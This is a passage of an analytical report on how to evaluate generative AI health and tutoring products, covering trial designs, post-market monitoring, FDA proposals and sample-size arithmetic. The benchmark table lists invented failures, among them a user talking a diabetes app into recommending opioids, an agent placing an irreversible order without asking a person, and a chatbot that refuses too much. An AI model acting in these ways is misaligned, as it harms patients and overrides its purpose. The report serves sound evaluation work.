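The comparison would need more people than the 227 in the original study. That study had nine kinds of session: a human therapist, four models alone, and the same four with Limbic's software. An even split gives about 25 people for each. By the rule *n* ≈ 16/*d*², that is only enough to detect a difference of at least 0.8 standard deviations between two models, so a moderate decline in skill could easily go unnoticed.

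Even a much larger set of ratings could not show whether the new model had changed what patients do. It might recommend the same exercises, but patients might enjoy talking to it so much that they spend the evening doing that instead of the exercises. Usage records would not be enough either, because people in Limbic's earlier trial used the app far more than the workbooks without getting better results.

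### Trials that can keep pace

To find out whether updates have changed a product's effect on users, researchers need a randomized comparison that continues while the product changes. Several study designs allow this kind of comparison.

| Design | What researchers randomize | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | The order in which sites get the product | The effect of offering it at a site | Later sites may get a newer version, which confuses the effects of version and time |
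| Platform trial | People, among the current versions and a shared control group | The effect of each version | The maker may replace a version before enough people have used it |
| Randomized encouragement | Who gets an invitation, training or reminders | The effect on people who use the product because of the encouragement | It needs a very large sample if encouragement barely changes use |
| Standing holdout | Which small share of people go without the product or its updates | The combined effect of the product and its updates | People in the holdout may find a substitute |

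A staggered rollout suits an organization that intends to give everyone the product. Suppose a health system has eight clinics and introduces the assistant at two each month, in random order. In the second month, researchers can compare four clinics that have the assistant with four that don't. By the fourth month, every clinic has it and the comparison is over. If the supplier releases a new model in the third month, only two clinics are still without the assistant and can serve as controls.

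Randomizing clinics also takes more patients than randomizing individuals, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. In an ordinary trial that assigns whole clinics, the number of patients rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With 200 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 5, so a trial that would need 178 people per group needs nearly 900. A staggered rollout can avoid some of this cost, because researchers can also compare each clinic with its own earlier results.

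Platform trials became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic. The British RECOVERY trial started in March 2020 with several treatments and one shared control group. By June it had found that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives and that hydroxychloroquine did not, and it later added other treatments. Researchers could test versions of an assistant this way, adding each new model as it appeared. They would have to compare each model's users only with people who joined the control group during the same period, since earlier participants may have differed.

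Such a trial can compare a version of the assistant with no assistant fairly quickly. If 100 people a month join each group, it will take less than two months to enroll the 178 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, plus the time for follow-up. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two good versions requires 6,400 people per group, which would take more than five years to enroll at the same rate.

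Randomized encouragement is useful for studying free assistants because researchers cannot stop the control group from using them. Researchers could offer half the participants a short training session and let everyone choose whether to use the assistant. Suppose 50% of the trained group and 30% of the others use it, and doing so improves outcomes by 0.4 standard deviations. The difference between the groups is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations, so the trial needs about 2,500 people in each. The training must also have no benefit of its own. A session that taught people how to describe symptoms might help them talk to their doctor even if they never opened the assistant.

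A standing holdout is probably the most practical design for a company with many users. Internet companies already withhold new features from a random few per cent of users, although they often measure clicks or sales. A health system could withhold an assistant from a random 5% of eligible patients for six months, then give it to them and choose a new 5%. To detect an effect of 0.1, it would need about 840 people in the holdout and 16,000 with the assistant. An even split would need far fewer people in total, with 1,600 in each group, but would deny the assistant to about twice as many.

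The result would show whether patients gain from having the assistant while the company keeps changing it, which is close to what a payer buys with a yearly subscription. It would not describe any single version. The company could also test its updates by keeping some users on an old version, as long as the supplier still runs that version and everyone gets the safety fixes.

### Monitoring after launch

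Post-market monitoring, which checks a product's performance and harms after it is in use, relies on several kinds of evidence besides repeated benchmarks. The FDA's paper includes review by clinicians, who would regularly read a sample of real conversations and judge them against criteria written in advance. They can notice problems nobody thought to test for, but a small sample will often miss rare errors. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, clinicians who read 500 have a 39% chance of seeing one, and they must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

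Automated graders can read every conversation. Innolitics suggests having clinicians label 1,000 reports, checking a language model against those labels, and then having the model grade the rest. It has also proposed that people audit the grader and require it to be right more than 95% of the time. That figure is not enough when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, a grader that approves every reply is right 99% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. The maker should report how many known dangerous replies the grader catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

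The grader needs its own change control, because an update from its supplier may change the product's scores even if the product stays the same. The FDA has asked how it should evaluate such automated supervisors, and it wants them to be as independent of the product's maker and the model's developer as human reviewers would have to be.

Drift detection is monitoring for gradual changes in the users, their data or the model. For the insulin app, the maker could track the average length of conversations, the share of patients who report low blood sugar, and how often the app locks because of an unexpected symptom. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the product has become worse, since the app may have started to reach older patients.

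In September 2025 the FDA asked for practical ways to measure performance and detect drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). MedTech Dive reported more than 100 replies. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, argued that models that don't change on their own may not need monitoring. Such models are easier to monitor, but they can still become outdated. If regulators withdraw a drug in June, a model last updated in January may keep recommending it.

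Incident reports come from patients, clinicians and makers who notice harm. They are the cheapest source of evidence and can reveal problems that were absent from reviewers' samples. The number of reports is a poor measure of how common the harm is, because many people never report it and some never learn that the advice was wrong. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to add risks specific to AI to its reporting system. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' group called the Light Collective, told the agency that patients also experience errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which reports rarely capture. Another patient, the AI strategist Dan Noyes, asked that patients be told when a model changes. That could improve the reports, because a patient who knows about an update is more likely to connect it with a new problem.

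Hospitals and device makers disagree about who should do the work. The hospital association noted that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, lack the staff. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups were still pressing the FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for safety and performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new requirements that would duplicate existing quality rules. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's paper gives makers the main responsibility. That seems right, because makers know which version produced each reply. But they often can't see whether the patient was hospitalized, so clinics and insurers will have to share some data.

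### Why faults are easier to find than benefit

A reviewer can recognize many faults from a single conversation. If a patient says her morning reading was 110 and the app records 180, the reviewer does not need a control group to know the app is wrong.

Benefit is harder to judge because, as in Medicare's ACCESS model, some people would have recovered anyway. If a company releases a new AI model in January and its users' average depression score improves by two points by May, the new model may have helped, or people may have felt better as the days got longer. The company may also have advertised to people with milder depression, who recover more easily.

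The same difficulty affects harms that are common even without the assistant. Some users of any popular assistant will become more depressed, and some will put off seeing a doctor. A reviewer can identify a reply that told someone not to seek help, but cannot tell from the conversations whether the assistant has made such delays more frequent. A randomized holdout could show this, if the researchers follow people without the assistant as carefully as those with it.

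### Moving the burden of evidence after launch

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative device in exchange for more monitoring after launch. There is a good case for this, because a premarket study covers one version in one group of people, while users can ask a generative product almost anything. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with monitoring and FDA applications, argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted, and that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics has a financial interest in the outcome, but the failures of Pear and Better Therapeutics make its concern about cost credible.

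Waiting may also harm patients. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the telehealth lobby ATA Action wants the FDA to compare an AI device with the care people would otherwise get. In some rural areas, that may be a six-month wait or no care at all. This is the right comparison for judging risk, but somebody has to measure it, because an assistant may be better than nothing for one patient and lead another to cancel an appointment.

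The main argument against the trade is that the proposed monitoring would not replace the missing evidence. Innolitics claims that the FDA would get more evidence. It would get more data, but repeated benchmarks, clinician review and drift detection all lack a control group, so the FDA could learn far more from them about errors than about whether patients recover. In Germany, 16 of the first 50 apps to finish their provisional period could not show a benefit, and the regulator learned this only because it required comparative studies.

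Companies also have less reason to look for problems once a product is earning money. Kayla Cristales, an attorney quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change. Such reporting could reveal obvious failures but is less likely to reveal a slow loss of benefit, which a company could miss without hiding anything.

The FDA may lack the legal power to enforce such an arrangement, and its paper leaves the question open. Lenz notes that current quality rules require new testing when a maker changes the design, but a generative product can drift without a design change. She also says that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after launch to fill gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

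The case for accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for evidence collected afterward is therefore much stronger for rare errors than for effectiveness. No affordable trial would find a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, so delaying launch to run one would achieve little. For effectiveness, the FDA could accept less evidence at launch if the maker had already arranged a staggered rollout or a holdout group and set a date for reporting the results.

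Covington estimates that a formal policy may take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. The agency now has more than 500 comments on the generative AI paper to consider, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In the meantime, makers may learn more from individual authorizations, as they did with the first change control plans.

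## How much evidence to require for which use

Regulators, insurers and schools must decide how much evidence to require before people use an AI product. A trial of several thousand patients would be excessive for a program that tidies up a doctor's notes, while testing a program on exam questions would be far too little if it treats suicidal patients. People disagree most about the products in between, and about what could replace a trial.

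### Four ways to set the standard

*Applying Evidence-Based Medicine Standards to Digital Tools* argues that drugs, talking therapies and software that treat the same condition should meet the same standard of evidence. A patient choosing between a pill, a therapist and an app could then compare them on that basis. But the standards for drugs and talking therapies now differ, because a drug company must run trials before selling a pill, while an American therapist needs a licence to practise but no authorization for a new method.

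The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, has argued that software needs its own evaluation standards. In its principles, it asks makers to publish trials with clinically meaningful outcomes and to keep collecting data once a product is in use. Separate rules make sense for updates, which pills don't have, but less sense for judging whether patients recover, because an ineffective treatment doesn't help a depressed person whether it comes as an app or a pill.

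Other researchers would assess medical AI roughly as doctors are assessed. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework in 2026, and Innolitics reports that the FDA also drew on papers by Patel and Blumenthal and by Freyer and colleagues. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's summary of two such papers, which describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules and propose licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation instead. Like a doctor, a chatbot can't be tested on every case it might meet.

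Passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. A person who passes has also spent years with patients, so examiners can assume a good deal of ordinary judgement, but a model can pass the same exam and still fail to ask how a headache started. A fault in a popular assistant can also affect everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a bad doctor may see a few thousand patients a year. Testing each new doctor in a trial would be impractical, but a trial of one product with millions of users would cost very little per user.

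Some doctors oppose licensing AI at all. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association in March (AMA, 2026) would have the association draft model laws against independent licences for AI "providers" and against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing. Licensing AI also raises a legal difficulty, because states license American doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

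England sorts products by function. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for, revised its evidence standards for digital health products in 2022. They have three tiers:

- Tier A covers products that save money or staff time without directly affecting patients' health, such as software for managing hospital wards.
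- Tier B covers products that give people health information or help them look after their own health.
- Tier C covers products that diagnose or treat a condition, or guide decisions about treatment. NICE expects the strongest evidence of effectiveness here.

Setting the evidence requirement by use is practical because a buyer can usually classify a product in a few minutes. A general assistant is harder to classify because, in one conversation, it may write to a user's landlord, explain what statins do, and advise the user to stop taking one.

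### The FDA's two scales

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests judging each function of a generative AI device on two scales, how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale runs from giving information without pointing to any action, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second runs from limited to severe harm. The examples in the table are the FDA's, as Innolitics reports them.

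| What the function does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts treatment with clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

The FDA would judge what a product does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. A chat that starts with general facts can become more directive as it goes on, so the agency would look at how whole conversations are likely to develop. It also counts false alarms as well as missed cases. A product that sends everyone to the emergency department never misses a heart attack, but it wastes people's time and crowds out patients who need care.

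According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether a function is riskier when patients use it than when clinicians do, because patients may be less able to tell whether an answer is reliable. The agency raises a similar question about generalists and specialists.

The two scales are better than a ranking by autonomy alone, which would treat all advice as safer than all action. But they leave out the number of users. A function with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per conversation is a minor concern in a single clinic but a much larger one in an assistant that has a hundred million health conversations a week.

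The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Covington also sees no sign that the FDA intends to create a separate standard of proof for generative AI.

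### Ten things to benchmark

A maker would test its product before sale on whichever of ten elements suited the product's use and risk. The elements come from the FDA's paper, as Innolitics lists them, and the failures are invented examples.

| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Reassuring a patient whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | A user talks a diabetes app into recommending opioids |
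| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | Giving confident advice on a question that divides specialists |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Missing a dangerous combination of drugs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settling on migraine without asking how the headache began |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Giving a small child an adult dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Explaining a treatment in words the patient can't follow |
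| Generalizability | Consistency | Changing the advice when a user rephrases the question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Misunderstanding people with a strong accent |
| Agentic ability | Acting safely over several steps | Placing an order that nobody can reverse, without asking a person |

The last element would apply only to products that carry out tasks on their own. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, because otherwise a chatbot that declines every difficult question would get an excellent safety score.

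This list covers much more than medical knowledge. For example, testing how well a product gathers information could reveal the fault behind GPT-4o's bad headache advice in the Oxford study. But a product could still pass all ten elements without improving any patient's health, because none of them measures what patients do afterwards.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not show how a product performs in real clinical use. It would therefore add "clinical confirmation", which could take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients to the product:

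1. Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs the product on information from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment: the product runs in a working clinic, but its outputs stay hidden and do not affect care.
3. Standardized patients: trained actors consult the product.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge how the product handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from AI.
5. Prospective study: researchers follow patients from the start, in some cases in a randomized trial.

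The agency writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case." That is clearly right for some products, such as a program that converts units.

But the first four forms don't test the same thing as a trial. In shadow deployment nobody acts on the advice, so the results can't show whether people would misunderstand it, ignore it or rely on it too much. Actors are useful for testing whether a product asks the right questions, provided they don't volunteer every fact in their script. Clinician adjudication can mislead because, as the Nigerian study showed, doctors working only from notes may see a much larger improvement than physicians who have examined the patients.

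The FDA also has to decide what to compare a product with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two of the agency's suggestions, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Either would do for judging the accuracy of an answer. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA could also compare the product with the care patients would probably get without it, such as a delayed appointment or no care. This comparison is the most useful for a patient, but it requires finding out what happens to people who don't have the product.

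Lenz argues that benchmarking and confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do, and that the hard part will be choosing sample sizes. The FDA concedes that such studies may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness. A company could test 300 conversations and estimate quite well how often its chatbot gives bad advice, but learn almost nothing about whether users recover.

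### Comments for and against

The arguments about generative AI predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device makers' group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, submitted a detailed comment by the October 2026 deadline. Its members include device makers and AI developers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports the two scales as a way to think about risk but objects to using them to decide a device's legal class or route to market. It asks for worked examples so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same spot. It also warns that sharp boundaries would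 encourage companies to design around the categories. That worry is reasonable, since companies can already influence how much evidence they need by their choice of predicate.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have makers show how well a product does each intended task, where it fails and what they have done about those failures. The objection to the word is fair, and the case for testing each task probably is too, because good results on ten tasks don't guarantee a good result on an eleventh. But such testing still measures the product's outputs rather than patients' health.

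The Chamber's argument against treating products for patients as riskier is only partly convincing. It contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine today, and these clearly differ in risk. But the risk of the same advice also depends on who reads it. Participants in the Oxford study often couldn't tell a model's good suggestions from its bad ones, which is the FDA's concern.

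The AMA calls for oversight based on risk that protects patients but still leaves room for innovation.

### A prescription chatbot for depression

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider the narrower case of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Covington identifies the meeting as one of two that led up to the discussion paper. The committee's advice does not bind the agency.

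Members generally favoured controlled trials. They were interested in suicidal thoughts and daily functioning as well as depression scores, and in follow-up long enough to show whether improvements last. They wanted clinicians to stay involved, particularly when a patient is in danger, and they were more cautious about children and adolescents than about adults.

The Therabot trial, which used a waiting list as its control and had eight weeks of follow-up, would only partly meet the committee's wishes. The TEMPO pilot, which has since admitted Limbic's telephone therapist, requires less evidence than the committee wanted.

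The caution about children seems justified. Teenagers' trial results could differ from adults' for many reasons, including how readily teenagers confide in a machine and whether their parents know about it, so a company that wants to treat teenagers should test its product on them.

### Rare harms need large trials

Suppose a company gives its chatbot to 300 people and none of them harms themselves. If the true rate of self-harm were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases would be

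0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The result is therefore just compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 people among a million users. The true rate could also be close to zero, and the trial is too small to distinguish these possibilities. For the same result in 106 people, the size of the Therabot group, the upper limit would be about 2.8%.

Some people with depression harm themselves whether or not they use a chatbot, so researchers also need a control group. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is approximately

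n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate without the product and p₂ the rate with it.

| Rate without the product | Rate with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.25% | 28,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

In the middle row, the product doubles the risk for people who use it, but only a quarter of those offered it do. Detecting even the easiest case, a rise from 1% to 2%, takes about thirteen times as many people as detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. A trial large enough to show that a product relieves depression can therefore still miss a doubling of self-harm.

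At least one trial was large enough to find such a harm. Simon and colleagues (JAMA, 2022) randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts at four American health systems to usual care, an offer of care management, or an offer of online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have trouble managing intense emotions. The skills included mindfulness and paced breathing, and a coach supported patients through online messages.

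Over 18 months, health and death records showed self-harm in 206 of 6,227 people offered the skills training and 162 of 6,187 in usual care, a difference of about seven per 1,000. The risk at any given time was 29% higher in the group offered training (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). Only 39% of those offered the training actively took part.

The interval starts barely above 1, so chance may explain some of the difference, and the increase in severe self-harm alone was not statistically significant. If the program did cause harm, nobody knows why. A brief course may have been a poor substitute for more intensive care, or some people may have felt worse when the exercises didn't help them. The result is uncomfortable because the program seemed safe. It taught skills from a therapy that had reduced self-harm in earlier trials, and clinicians reviewing the lessons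 would probably have approved them.

With 300 people in each group, the same rates would have produced about ten cases against eight, and nobody would have noticed.

### What waiting costs

Requiring trials delays access for people who might benefit. Suppose 100,000 people would use a new chatbot in its first year, and one in twenty would recover from depression because of it. Delaying it for a year would mean 5,000 fewer recoveries. Suppose instead that the chatbot does nothing for depression and raises the share of users who harm themselves from 1% to 2%. Releasing it would lead to 1,000 more people harming themselves. A company can't be sure from good benchmark scores which of these chatbots it has.

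It makes sense to vary the size and timing of the trial. A trial of about 356 people could detect a moderate benefit, with follow-up completed in a few months. Requiring 4,600 people before any sale would keep most small companies out of the market. Companies could instead continue the randomized comparison while the product reaches its first patients, provided someone is committed to stopping if self-harm increases.

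A more rigorous objection to requiring trials is that many people already consult general assistants about depression, and nobody had to test those. If it takes three years to prove that a supervised chatbot works, some of its potential patients will spend those years talking to a general assistant instead.

The American Medical Association wants a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without regulatory review, according to HealthcareNOW Radio's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*. It also wants Congress to have agencies clarify when an AI tool counts as a medical device. The ban's effect would depend largely on how it defined treatment. It would be unworkable if it covered every sympathetic reply to an unhappy user, and it would change very little if it covered only explicit claims to treat a condition.

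A prescription product shouldn't be exempt from a trial just because untested general assistants exist. It makes more sense to use one of those assistants as the control, and to ask for trials of the assistants too.

### Drafting clinical notes

A clinic can learn from a benchmark most of what it needs to know about a program that drafts notes. The test should use recordings of ordinary visits, including noisy ones and ones with interpreters, and count invented facts, omissions and wrong doses separately. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a missing penicillin allergy matters much more than awkward wording.

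Time saved is an outcome that a trial can measure cheaply. A hospital could randomly choose which clinicians get the program for two months, then compare how long the two groups spend on records, including time spent correcting drafts. NICE would treat a tool that only saves time as tier A. The trial need not follow patients' health unless the maker claims that better notes lead to better care, or clinicians start relying on the program to suggest diagnoses.

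### Answering health questions

The licensing approach fits this use best, because no set of trials could cover everything people ask. Benchmarks can show whether an assistant correctly identifies drug interactions and the signs of a stroke, and whether it gives consistent advice when a question is reworded. Tests with actors can show whether it asks for missing facts. An assistant that fails any of these tests is not ready, even if it is popular.

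An assistant should not need an outcome trial before it may explain what cholesterol is. The case for requiring one is much stronger when a product tells people whether to go to hospital or change their medicine. Its maker should have to show that users with urgent problems get care in time and that the product doesn't send many others to emergency departments unnecessarily.

### Treating depression

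A benchmark can rule out some bad products that claim to treat depression, but it can't establish that a good one works. It can show that a chatbot misses hints of suicide, encourages delusions or forgets what a patient said last week. Clinicians can also rate the chatbot's technique. But neither the benchmark nor the ratings measure whether patients recover, and the skills program in the JAMA trial is a reason not to assume that a product built on sound techniques is safe.

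The standard for drugs comes closest to what this use requires, though companies should have more choice of control group. A company should run a randomized trial before sale, comparing its product with usual care or a general assistant, and measure symptoms, functioning and self-harm for at least several months. It needs a sham control only if it claims that a particular technique causes the benefit. A product for people at high risk of suicide should go through the larger trial before wide release, because harm is more likely and harder to undo.

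### Tutoring

The FDA doesn't regulate tutoring, and schools can buy an AI tutor without any regulator checking that it works. Benchmarks can test whether the tutor solves problems correctly, finds the mistake in a pupil's working and gives a hint without giving away the answer, but they can't show whether pupils learn, as the conflicting results of the three tutoring trials suggest.

A trial of an AI assistant for pupils should measure their scores on a later test taken without AI, because the assistant can raise homework marks by doing the homework for them. Schools already give such tests, so the main expense is enrolling enough pupils. To detect a gain of 0.07 standard deviations, roughly the gain from a year of using Khanmigo, a trial would need about 3,300 pupils per group, and more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils.

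A school can reasonably start without that proof, because pupils can usually catch up after a term of poor maths teaching. It could introduce the tutor in randomly chosen classes and compare their results with those of the other classes before paying for the rest. A national education ministry buying for a million children has much less excuse to skip the trial, since the same small loss would affect every child.
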